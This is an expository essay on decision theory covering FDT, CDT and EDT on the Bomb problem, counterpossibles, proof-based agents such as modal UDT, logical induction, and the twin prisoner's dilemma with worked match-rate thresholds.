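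An agent who sees a bomb in Left and an empty box that costs $100 in Right could have come to face this choice in two ways. In one case, a predictor simulates her looking at a bomb and puts a real bomb in Left only if the simulation takes Right. In the other, somebody puts a bomb in Left for everyone. CDT and EDT agents treat the two cases as the same problem and pay the $100. An FDT agent pays only in the second, where her decision function doesn't affect whether there is a bomb. Demski concludes that FDT agents, unlike CDT and EDT agents, take the prior probabilities to be part of a decision problem.

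Some descriptions can't be true of every agent. In the exchange MIRI published, Soares describes someone who can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would normally do. If that happens, she will also need $1,000 of hospital care. Soares also stipulates that she knows she will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits her.

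An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean losing $900 overall, so she takes the $1 and the description is true of her. A CDT or FDT agent sees that her choice doesn't affect the ray and takes the $100, which makes the description false, so no one could put her in this situation. Applying Demski's demand reveals such cases, and a problem that no procedure can create for an agent doesn't test her decision theory.

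MacAskill doubts that average success by the prior probabilities is a sensible standard. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He thinks that by this standard she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that the standard applies to policies. If she started out 70% confident that she would prefer avocado, a policy of always choosing avocado has a 70% chance of getting her the sandwich she prefers. A policy of tasting both and choosing the one she likes better is certain to do so, so it is better even by the prior probabilities. The best policy here agrees with ordinary updating, but in Bomb the two disagree, because what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects whether she sees one.

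### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is the first premise of this argument:

1. An agent who is certain which state the world is in, and what each act would pay, should choose the act that pays most.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that Left contains a bomb, and she knows what would happen if she took either box.
3. Losing $100 is better than burning to death.
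4. So she should take Right.
5. An FDT agent takes Left.
6. So FDT gives the wrong answer.

Nobody disputes premise 3. Premise 5 holds only if the simulation sees a bomb. One objection to premise 2 is that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever she counts as evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well. Premise 2 is also doubtful if the agent might be the simulation, because if she is, taking Left wouldn't burn her.

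Most of the dispute is about premise 1. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who lost a bet at excellent odds, even though the bet was a good one. A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compares it to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed.

The same editor offers a counterexample to Guaranteed Payoffs. A reliable predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. The agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't, but the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would pay after losing. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet. But after losing, she is certain that paying will cost her $1 and gain her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to refuse to pay. If she follows the principle, the predictor never pays her.

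The comparisons with the gambler and the passengers are less convincing. The gambler has already lost his money, whereas the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. She is more like a passenger on a falling plane who has a parachute. Boarding may have been sensible, but that is no reason not to use the parachute. A functional decision theorist could reply that using a parachute doesn't make planes more likely to crash, whereas a policy of taking Right leads the predictor to plant a bomb in almost every case.

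The dispute is over whether outcomes that the agent knows did not happen can still count for or against her act. Guaranteed Payoffs assumes that they cannot, and Demski's standard assumes that they can. "Doing better" is ambiguous in the same way. As Schwarz observes, CDT agents do better if we compare only agents who already face the blackmailer. FDT agents can do better if we also count how often each kind of agent faces one.

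### Acts and commitments

Some writers think the two sides evaluate different things. In the *Critique*, MacAskill recommends a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. On this view, it can be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a person who cooperates, for example if other people can tell what sort of person one is.

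Schmied (2026) makes a related proposal in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. LessWrong is an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of FDT. Schmied suggests that decision theory is about which choices are rational, while FDT's supporters have mostly been studying what an agent should commit her future self to do. He recommends that everyone make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing.

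One of Schmied's examples is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and takes her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. Once she is safe, she gains nothing by paying. Someone who has made the general commitment pays anyway, and Schmied argues that she can do so without believing that paying is rational in the decision theorist's sense.

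Schmied also rewrites Bomb, partly because he finds the original underspecified. In his version, which doesn't mention a simulation, the predictor has predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left box. This removes the original's ambiguity about what the simulation sees, and the agent no longer has an obvious reason to wonder whether she is a simulation. A person who made the commitment beforehand still takes Left.

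The proposal narrows the disagreement over Bomb. Both sides can agree that committing to Left was worthwhile before the prediction, and that taking Right has the better outcome once the bomb is there. They can still disagree about someone who never made the commitment. Wei Dai, who originated UDT, objected in the comments that he didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational without first ruling out an account on which an agent does what is rational at all times.

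Schmied's own view is closer to Wei Dai's than his proposal suggests. When a reader compared the dispute to the one between act and rule utilitarianism, Schmied replied that FDT's supporters go further and claim that the seemingly irrational act is itself correct. He agrees with them, but thinks they can't justify the claim without metaphysics.

Commitments also don't settle the twin dilemma unless we know when the twin came into existence. Suppose a CDT agent can bind herself on Monday to an act in Friday's game. If someone copies her on Tuesday, the copy inherits her commitment, so binding herself to cooperate causes both players to cooperate and gets her $1,000,000. She therefore makes the commitment. If someone copied her on Sunday, the commitment affects only her own act and costs her $1,000 whatever the copy does, so she refuses. An FDT agent who shares a decision function with her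 copy on Friday cooperates in both cases. The usual statement of the problem specifies that the two players think alike, but not when they became copies.

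## What else changes when the function's output is supposed different

Even if a statement of the twin dilemma includes both players' source code, everything each of them sees, and the date on which one was copied from the other, an FDT agent still has to compare two outputs of her decision function. But the function and its input are fixed, so it has only one possible output, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one possible sum. If that output is "cooperate", then "if the output were 'defect', both players would defect" is a counterpossible, a conditional whose antecedent could not be true. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT needs counterpossibles and consider the lack of a satisfactory account of them FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

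### Whether a complete description is enough

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a difficulty for a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. The agent will perform exactly one act, and we can deduce which one from a full enough description of the agent and environment. But we can't deduce from that description what would happen if she performed a different act. For that we need a theory of counterfactual reasoning, and Soares and Fallenstein think no satisfactory one exists.

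An exact copy is the simplest case. Two programs with the same code and input have the same output, so supposing that one output is different means supposing that both are.

Suppose that Ann's and Ben's programs have unrelated code, and that both in fact cooperate. Then "Ann's program cooperates if and only if Ben's does" is a theorem, because both sides are true. But the theorem would hold however little the programs had in common, so it is no reason to think that Ben's program would have defected if Ann's had. When Ann supposes that her program's output is "defect", she expects $1,001,000 if Ben's output stays fixed and $1,000 if it changes with hers. Two people who agree about every line of both programs can therefore disagree about what Ann should do, because they also need a rule for which mathematical facts to change together.

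### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz doubts that such a rule exists. He starts with the best-known use of impossible suppositions, proof by contradiction. To show there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, however absurd B is.

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a function's output both is and isn't "one box". Then the statement "the output is 'one box', or box B contains a million" is true because its first half is true. But the output also isn't "one box", so box B must contain a million. The same steps prove that box B is empty, or, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square.

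In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett considers an agent whose function in fact outputs "one box", which is worth $990,000. To evaluate two-boxing under FDT, the agent supposes that the output is "both boxes", which contradicts the mathematical facts. From this contradiction she can derive that two-boxing would get her $1,001,000, or any other amount, so FDT could recommend either act.

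This argument assumes that whatever follows logically from the supposed output also depends on it subjunctively. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent follows the arrows in a graph instead of deriving everything she can, and no arrow leads to an absurd conclusion, such as that a round square exists. The graph excludes such conclusions only because somebody has already decided which consequences to include.

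Schwarz also doubts that the agent's credences are still probabilities once she supposes something impossible. If they are probabilities, she must be at least as confident of a statement's consequences as she is of the statement. Elementary arithmetic implies that 6288 + 1048 is not 3159. If she supposes that it is 3159 but stays certain of elementary arithmetic, she breaks this requirement. If she gives up elementary arithmetic, she may no longer be sure whether 0 = 1, and Schwarz thinks we then can't predict what else she would believe.

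This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximization from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that an agent's credences stay coherent under a supposition, and that when she supposes that she performs an act, she is certain under that supposition that she performs it. FDT seems to violate the second assumption too. When a blackmail victim supposes that FDT recommends refusing to pay, she imagines a world in which she probably receives no threat and so has nothing to refuse.

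Finally, Schwarz asks what happens to the function's outputs for other problems. Suppose an FDT agent is choosing between a red pen and a blue one, and the red pen is worth $1 more to her. Far away, another FDT agent is deciding whether to keep $1,000,000 or send it to her. In fact, FDT outputs "red" for the first problem and "keep" for the second. If the first output were "blue", would the second still be "keep"? If she thinks there is a 1% chance that it would be "send", choosing the blue pen gains her $10,000 on average and costs her $1. She would then choose the blue pen because a different choice in an unrelated problem would benefit her.

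Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of the transparent boxes suggests an answer. Their graph has separate nodes for the function's output when the box is full and its output when the box is empty. The agent changes the first and leaves the second at whatever probability she already gave it. But the outputs for other inputs can't always be held fixed. The program in the red room cooperates only because its output for a blue room changes along with its output for a red one. So FDT needs to keep the pens separate from the distant million while linking the two rooms. A graph can record this distinction, but it doesn't explain why the cases differ.

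### The closest world in which a sum is false

The usual way to evaluate "if A were true, B would be true" is to check whether B is true in the possible world most like ours where A is true. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill applies this test to impossible suppositions, such as 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he thinks the closest such world would have radically different laws, would contain nothing of value, and might have no atoms or electrons. He expects the same of a world in which FDT has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly don't want the agent to imagine a world like that.

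If MacAskill is right about these worlds, an agent would have reason to choose whatever her function actually outputs. An agent whose function outputs "both boxes" would compare about $1,000 in the actual world with a world without atoms, and she would take both boxes. The same kind of comparison would lead an agent whose function outputs "one box" to take one.

### Local questions and uncertain mathematics

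Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition, because she only has to answer local questions, such as how a particular predictor's prediction would change if her function had a different output. People can already, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and take this into account.

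Testing whether large numbers are prime is a more precise example. A common test runs a series of random checks, and a composite number passes each check at most a quarter of the time. If a number passes 20 checks, the tester reasons that a composite number would have had less than a one in a trillion chance of doing so. This calculation is precise and useful even if the number is prime and so could not have been composite.

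The tester can do this because a theorem covers every composite number. An FDT agent can't tell from the predictor's accuracy alone whether to use a similar rule. The predictor is right about 99% of people, whatever they choose, and the agent could apply that figure to the impossible case in which the agent's function has a different output. But a predictor who looks only at nationality can have the same record, and an FDT agent is supposed to ignore that correlation.

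The comparison with unproved conjectures has a similar limitation. A mathematician who wonders what would be true if a conjecture were false usually doesn't know whether it is false, so she can treat its falsity as something she might learn. But an FDT agent must be able to evaluate two-boxing even if she is sure her function outputs "one box". Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "true" operator that would revise her probabilities to fit any mathematical supposition, but they say it isn't clear how to define one. Their formula therefore takes the graph as given.

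A variant, FDT′, seems to avoid impossible suppositions. The agent supposes that she uses a different function, rather than that her own function has a different output. She imagines using each function from a list of candidates, then does what the best one would do.

In Newcomb's problem, this variant faces a dilemma. Suppose the predictor studied the agent's actual function, d. If the agent imagines that only she uses a different function, the prediction stays the same and she takes both boxes. For the prediction to match her choice, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like the other function. This again raises the question of how people would predict d if it behaved in a way it can't.

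The argument depends on describing the predictor as someone who studied d. If we say instead that she studied the agent, then she would have found whatever function the agent had, and we don't have to suppose anything impossible.

### Two readings of "the agent's algorithm"

Kocurek develops this second description in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. Kocurek prefers CDT but argues that FDT's problem with counterpossibles rarely arises for people and can be solved where it does.

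The argument uses a distinction between two ways of reading a description. Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 8. "The winning number could have been odd" is true if it means that an odd number could have won, but false if it means that 8 could have been odd. Philosophers call the first reading *de dicto* and the second *de re*.

"If my decision algorithm had a different output" has the same two readings. On the *de re* reading, the agent supposes that the function she actually uses gives an output it can't give. On the *de dicto* reading, she supposes that whatever function she was using had a different output, which is possible because she could have used a different function.

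Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading is enough to give the verdicts FDT's supporters want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem and Death in Damascus. If the agent had used an algorithm that outputs one-boxing, a reliable predictor would probably have predicted it. If she had used an algorithm that outputs smoking, she would have been no more likely to have been born with the lesion. The *de dicto* reading also suits people better, since they rarely know which function describes how they decide, and their calculations should reflect this uncertainty.

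Given some modest assumptions, the two readings coincide for an agent who is certain that she would be using the same function even if its output were different. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness. A person might come close to meeting it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist might be so convinced of a theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, which are the kind FDT's developers had in mind, and these agents do have to deal with counterpossibles.

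The *de dicto* reading doesn't preserve every verdict, though. Suppose two agents on opposite sides of the universe arrived independently at the same decision function and now play the twin dilemma. On the *de re* reading, we suppose that this function has a different output. Both agents would then act differently, so they cooperate. On the *de dicto* reading, we suppose that one agent used a different function. The other would still have used the original one, so each agent treats the other's act as fixed and defects. Yudkowsky and Soares intended subjunctive dependence to cover agents like these.

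Even with an ordinary twin, the agent needs to know how she would have come to use a different function. If an accident had changed only her, her twin would still have used the old one, but a different shared upbringing might have changed both. Barnett, who also prefers the *de dicto* reading, stipulates that the twin uses whatever function the agent uses. Barnett then recommends a causal theory in which the agent evaluates having been the kind of person who performs a given act.

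For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek mentions three kinds of account:

- Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank all of them by similarity to ours.
- Others add mathematical facts to causal models, as the FDT graph does.
- Others treat an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what some of our words mean.

Kocurek uses the last idea to answer Schwarz's objection about probabilities. If an agent imagines that a statement A and its negation are both true, her credences seem to break the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A add up to 1. But the rule applies to the ordinary negation that a theorist uses to describe her, and the agent's own word "not" may have shifted in meaning within the supposition. She can therefore give A and her own "not A" a probability of 1 each, while the ordinary negation of A has a probability of 0.

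This shows that the credences can be coherent, but the agent must still find out which conditionals are true. Kocurek suggests that she consider other interpretations of her words along with possible worlds, and check what holds wherever the supposition is true. Suppose she interprets "+" so that "6288 + 1048" refers to 3159. If she also imagines that two calculators correctly compute whatever "+" refers to, both display 3159, but if she keeps their wiring as it is, both display 7336. An FDT agent needs the first kind of interpretation, on which the predictor's model changes along with the function. Kocurek concedes that which interpretations are reasonable depends on context, so the problem remains. One suggestion in the paper is to let artificial agents learn which graphs work best in a range of typical situations.

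### Replacing the supposition with a conditional credence

An agent could avoid counterpossibles by asking what she would expect if she learned that her algorithm outputs "one box". Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, which compares policies by ordinary conditional probability without first updating on the agent's observations.

Suppose again that the predictor tests for a two-boxing gene, that half the population has it, and that the predictor is right about 99% of people. If the agent learned that her algorithm takes one box, she would become 99% confident that she lacks the gene and that box B is full, so she would take one box. But FDT is supposed to hold her genes fixed and take both boxes. Similarly, learning that her algorithm smokes would be evidence that she has the lesion, so she would not smoke.

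A defender could let the agent's conditional credences affect only her beliefs about other algorithms. Cancer isn't an algorithm, so she would ignore its correlation with smoking. Bentham's Bulldog responds with the variant in which the harm comes from an algorithm that checks people for the lesion. Smoking is then evidence that an algorithm will produce a harmful output, so under the repaired theory she again shouldn't smoke.

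Whether the argument succeeds depends on what the agent knows about herself. Suppose she can read her own program but hasn't yet worked out what it will do. Her genes may have affected which program she has, but once she knows the program, its output is no further evidence about her genes. If the predictor used a gene test, she stays 50% confident that the box is full whatever the output is, so she takes both boxes. If the predictor simulated her program, its output is evidence about the prediction, so she takes one box. FDT's supporters want both of these verdicts. The same reasoning deals with the lesion-checking algorithm if her program includes her desires.

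However, an EDT agent with the same self-knowledge would give the same answers, so the conditional theory avoids the bad verdicts without differing from EDT. Most people can't read their own programs, so the objection still applies to them.

This theory and ordinary EDT give different verdicts on the termite letter. An ordinary EDT agent pays even if she knows her own program. An agent who considers her function's output before updating on the letter refuses, because a policy of paying is no evidence about whether she has termites. An updateless EDT agent refuses for the same reason, so the label Bentham's Bulldog chose fits this case well.

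Conditioning on a function's output instead of a physical act can change the verdict, as the cosmic-ray problem shows. An agent can take $1 or $100, and a ray that reverses her act also costs her $1,000 in hospital bills. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a million chance of a ray and a one in a billion chance that her function outputs "$100". If she took the $100, a ray would be by far the most likely explanation, so given that act she expects to lose about $899. An EDT agent therefore takes the $1, whether or not she is updateless. But if she conditions on the function's output being "$100", she has no reason to suspect a ray, and she expects to gain almost exactly $100. A theory that conditions on the output is therefore closely related to EDT but not the same.

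Both theories fail if the agent is certain of her choice. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which is 0/0 if she is certain that A is false. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as a problem for any agent who knows herself well enough to predict what she will do.

### An agent that searches for proofs

A program can also compare its acts by proving conditionals about them. Suppose it has its own source code and the code of its environment, and looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do *a*, I get *u*". In the twin dilemma, the environment contains an exact copy of the program:

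1. The program proves that its output equals the copy's, because both have the same code and the same input. It doesn't need to know what the output is.
2. It proves "if I cooperate, I get $1,000,000", because the copy would cooperate too.
3. It proves "if I defect, I get $1,000", because the copy would defect too.
4. It compares the two amounts and cooperates.

The program doesn't need a separate theory of subjunctive dependence, because the link to the copy is part of the proof. But it will cooperate for this reason only if it finds these proofs and acts on them. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple choice, with no copy or predictor, to show how another proof can mislead it.

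In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10. The environment is a program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof that taking $5 leads to one amount and taking $10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds one and takes the $5, even though taking the $10 would pay more.

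To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true, whatever comes after "then".
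4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem also allows the two FairBots studied by Barasz and colleagues to cooperate. As *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) explains, the proof constructs a sentence that means "if this sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate", and then verifies it. Here the same method makes a false belief about a rejected option self-fulfilling. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent does get $5, and its claim about the $10 is true as a matter of logic. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't necessarily help either, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded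 Agents* proves a version of the theorem for agents that can search only up to a limit.

The same thing can happen in the twin dilemma. Suppose a program defects if it proves that defecting pays more than cooperating, and otherwise cooperates. Let P now be "if I defect, I get $1,000, and if I cooperate, I get $0". If P had a proof, the program and its copy would both defect, so the first half of P would be true, and the second half would be true because its "if" clause would be false. By the same steps as before, P has a proof, so both defect. Another program with the same proof system, facing its own exact copy, might find the correct proof first and cooperate. Even knowing all the code of the agent and its environment, we can't say which act the code supports without choosing a method of reasoning about the alternatives.

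In 2011, developers of these agents used a precaution called the chicken rule. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't perform some act, and if it finds one, it performs that act. The environment's code implies that taking $10 gets the agent $10, so a proof that taking it gets the agent $0 would also show that the agent won't take it. With the rule and a long enough search, the agent would find this out and take the $10, so the proof would have a false conclusion. A sound proof system can't prove anything false, so the spurious proof can't exist.

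### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is a version of UDT that Vladimir Slepnev formulated in provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that some act would lead to it, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

This order avoids the trap in the five-and-ten problem. The agent starts with the $10 outcome. A sound system can't prove that taking $5 leads to $10, because the agent would then take the $5 and get only $5. The agent finds a proof that taking $10 leads to $10, so it takes the $10. In the twin dilemma, it can't prove that defecting gets it $1,001,000, because it and its copy would then both defect and get $1,000 each. It goes on to the next-best outcome, proves that cooperating gets it $1,000,000, and cooperates.

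*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a more general guarantee for problems in which the outcome provably depends only on which act the agent chooses, not on how it chooses. In these problems, modal UDT does at least as well as any other decision theory of the same formal kind, provided its proof system is strong enough to prove what the other theory would do and what it would get.

This condition matters because any particular version of modal UDT does badly in some problem that rewards agents only for their acts, even though a simple alternative does well in it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to problems whose outcome depends on whether a predictor can prove what the agent will do. For at least one pair of such problems, no modal decision theory can do as well as possible in both. Modal UDT therefore handles an exact copy better than it handles a predictor who reasons about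 the agent.

### Logical induction

Proofs are also of little use to an agent who can only judge a mathematical statement probable. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of pi until it has time to calculate the digit.

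An agent that uses logical induction can be unsure of its own function's output while it deliberates. Both outputs then have probabilities above zero, so it can calculate what to expect given each one without dividing by zero. These conditional probabilities can still be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent who wrongly expects an act to turn out badly won't perform it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. If it becomes more and more certain that it won't take the $10, it has less and less evidence about what would happen if it did.

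The agent could test its beliefs by sometimes acting at random, but in the twin dilemma the result depends on where the randomness comes from. Suppose two copies play many rounds and usually defect, but each independently cooperates in a random 1% of rounds.

- When an agent cooperates, its copy cooperates 1% of the time, so it gets 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average.
- When it defects, it gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

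If the two agents have separate sources of random numbers, both learn that defecting pays $1,000 more, which matches CDT's verdict. If they share a source, they always experiment in the same rounds. Each then gets $1,000,000 when it cooperates and $1,000 when it defects, so both learn to cooperate.

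## How strong the link to an imperfect twin must be

People don't have exact copies, and even a program may play against another that is only similar to it. Under EDT, whether an agent should cooperate with such a twin depends on how often their acts match, while under FDT it depends on how likely it is that the twin's act depends on the agent's decision function.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, treated any fellow prisoner as an imperfect copy of the agent. His argument has six steps:

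1. We can describe the prisoner's dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. Neither can affect whether she gets her own million.
2. Newcomb's problem differs only in the condition for the million, which is that a predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000.
3. The prediction need not come first. If the agent can't affect it, the predictor could make it during or after her choice.
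4. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough that the million depends on some process whose outcome could support a prediction of her choice.
5. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it may be unreliable.
6. The replica that is easiest to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner. So each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem.

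Lewis was a two-boxer and would have taken the $1,000 in both problems, however alike the prisoners were. He used the argument to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach us anything, pointing out that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

Step 4 causes no problem for the two older theories, because a CDT agent ignores the process and an EDT agent needs to know only how well it predicts. It does cause a problem for FDT, because a gene test could also support a prediction, and an FDT agent treats a gene test differently from a simulation. Lewis then discusses only replicas, but a poor replica might match the agent for many different reasons. His argument therefore shows that the two problems share everything CDT and EDT take into account, but not that they share a link.

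### The match rate that EDT requires

Lewis also worked out how reliable the replica has to be before EDT and CDT disagree. As before, let r be the match rate, and suppose it is the same whether the agent cooperates or defects. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, so an EDT agent again cooperates if r is above 0.5005. Below that, all the theories recommend defecting, though Lewis was still willing to call the case a version of Newcomb's problem.

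The threshold is low only because the million is much larger than the thousand. If the large prize is m and the small one is t, the match rate must exceed (1 + t/m)/2. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example with prizes of $1,100 and $1,000, for which the threshold is about 0.9545.

Schwarz describes his version of the twin dilemma in years of prison. If both players stay silent, each serves 1 year. If both confess, each serves 5. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. Schwarz doesn't calculate any thresholds, so the ones below for his sentences, like those for FDT, are illustrations worked out from the payoffs. An EDT agent expects to serve:

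- Stay silent: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 10 = 10 − 9r years
- Confess: r × 5 + (1 − r) × 0 = 5r years

She stays silent if 14r > 10, which means r must be above 5/7, or about 0.714. With a twin who matches her 60% of the time, she would cooperate in the dollar version of the dilemma but confess in the prison version.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* states that any ordinary two-player dilemma can take the form of Lewis's boxes. This is true of how the players rank the outcomes, but not of how much they gain or lose. In Lewis's boxes, defecting always gains the agent $1,000. Under Schwarz's prison sentences, confessing saves her 1 year if her twin is silent and 5 years if her twin confesses.

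This difference matters when the match rate isn't the same for both acts. Lewis averages the probability of a match if the agent cooperates and the probability if she defects. An EDT agent needs only this average for the boxes, but she needs both probabilities for the sentences. Suppose a twin matches silence 90% of the time and confession 50% of the time. The agent expects 1.9 years if she stays silent and 2.5 if she confesses, so she stays silent. If we swap the two percentages, the average is still 70%, but she expects 5.5 years for silence and 4.5 for confessing, so she confesses.

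### Why the players expect to match

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel objected to Lewis in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. Badici explains that Sobel concentrated on cases of near-certainty, in which two conditions can come apart:

- In a near-certain Newcomb problem, whichever act the agent performs, it is nearly certain that the prediction matches that act.
- In a near-certain prisoner's dilemma, it is nearly certain that the two players will do the same thing.

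Suppose an agent is 99% sure that she will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that the other player will defect. The probability that they act alike is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 98%. But if she cooperates, the other player is still 99% likely to defect. Her expected payoff is therefore $10,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting, so even an EDT agent defects. The overall match rate alone does not determine what an EDT agent should do.

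Badici accepts cases like this but doesn't think they refute Lewis. On Badici's reading, a good replica is someone who reasons as the agent does. Two people can be likely to make the same choice without reasoning alike. Sobel himself counted psychological twins as facing a Newcomb problem, because their similar thinking makes each one's act evidence about the other's.

Sobel later applied the same restriction in the other direction in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, arguing that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are dilemmas in which the agent and the predictor would both prefer correctly predicted one-boxing to correctly predicted two-boxing.

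José Luis Bermúdez made a stronger objection in 2013. According to Badici, it has two steps. First, a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem only if the players know they are similar enough to serve as simulations of each other. Second, if they know this, they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they act differently. That leaves two outcomes instead of four, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

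Badici rejects the first step, because Lewis's argument doesn't need a reliable replica. At a match rate of 51%, an EDT agent expects $510,000 from cooperating and $491,000 from defecting. She cooperates even though she thinks there is a 49% chance that the two acts will differ, so she regards all four outcomes as possible. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also defends Lewis against Bermúdez. Bermúdez's objection is stronger against identical twins, for whom the mismatched outcomes are impossible.

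Bermúdez later added that the prisoners each choose in light of the other's choice, whereas the predictor doesn't really choose, because she practically knows what the agent will do, her act follows from it, and she has no preferences over the outcomes. Badici replied that a reliable predictor can still be wrong, that the agent's choice doesn't cause the prediction, and that a predictor presumably prefers to be right.

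Even if Badici is right, a twin estimates how similar the two players are, which a predictor need not do. If her estimate is lower than the agent's, she may defect when the agent cooperates. The match rate among other pairs of players may therefore be a poor guide to whether these two will choose alike.

### The link credence that FDT requires

An FDT agent needs a credence q that the twin is linked to her. Suppose a linked twin always does what she does, and an unlinked twin cooperates with probability c whatever she does.

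With the dollar payoffs, if there is a link, cooperating gets her $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If there is no link, cooperating costs her $1,000. She therefore cooperates if

999,000q > 1,000(1 − q), or q > 0.001.

The value of c doesn't matter, because defecting gains her the same $1,000 whether an unlinked twin cooperates or defects.

With Schwarz's sentences, c does matter. If there is a link, staying silent saves the agent 4 years. If there isn't, it costs her 1 year when the twin is silent and 5 years when the twin confesses, an average of c × 1 + (1 − c) × 5 = 5 − 4c years. She stays silent if

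4q > (1 − q)(5 − 4c).

| Chance that an unlinked twin stays silent (c) | Link credence needed for silence (q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 1/5, or 0.2 |
| 1/2 | above 3/7, or about 0.43 |
| 0 | above 5/9, or about 0.56 |

An agent who thinks there is a 30% chance that her twin's choice is linked to hers should stay silent if unlinked twins always stay silent, but confess if they always confess. She therefore needs a view about how unlinked twins behave before she can reach a verdict.

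For the dollar payoffs, FDT's threshold of 0.001 and EDT's threshold of 0.5005 can amount to the same test. Suppose linked twins always match the agent, while unlinked twins cooperate half the time and so match her half the time. If her credence in the link is q, the match rate is q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2. A link credence of 0.001 then gives a match rate of 0.5005. With the prison sentences, a link credence of 3/7 gives a match rate of 5/7. So if the link is the only reason the two acts match more often than chance, EDT and FDT agents cooperate with the same imperfect twins.

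### A high match rate without a link

The theories disagree when the acts match for some other reason. Suppose an organiser pairs strangers who carry the same variant of a gene that affects how people play. Whichever act one member chooses, the other chooses the same act 99% of the time. The agent doesn't know which variant she has, and she is certain that the other player's act does not depend on her decision function. So r = 0.99 and q = 0.

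An EDT agent compares $990,000 with $11,000, as in Newcomb's problem, and cooperates. An FDT agent treats the other player's act as fixed, so she defects for the extra $1,000. If the organiser had paired linked twins with the same match rate, the FDT agent would have cooperated. The match rate therefore can't settle the dispute between EDT and FDT.

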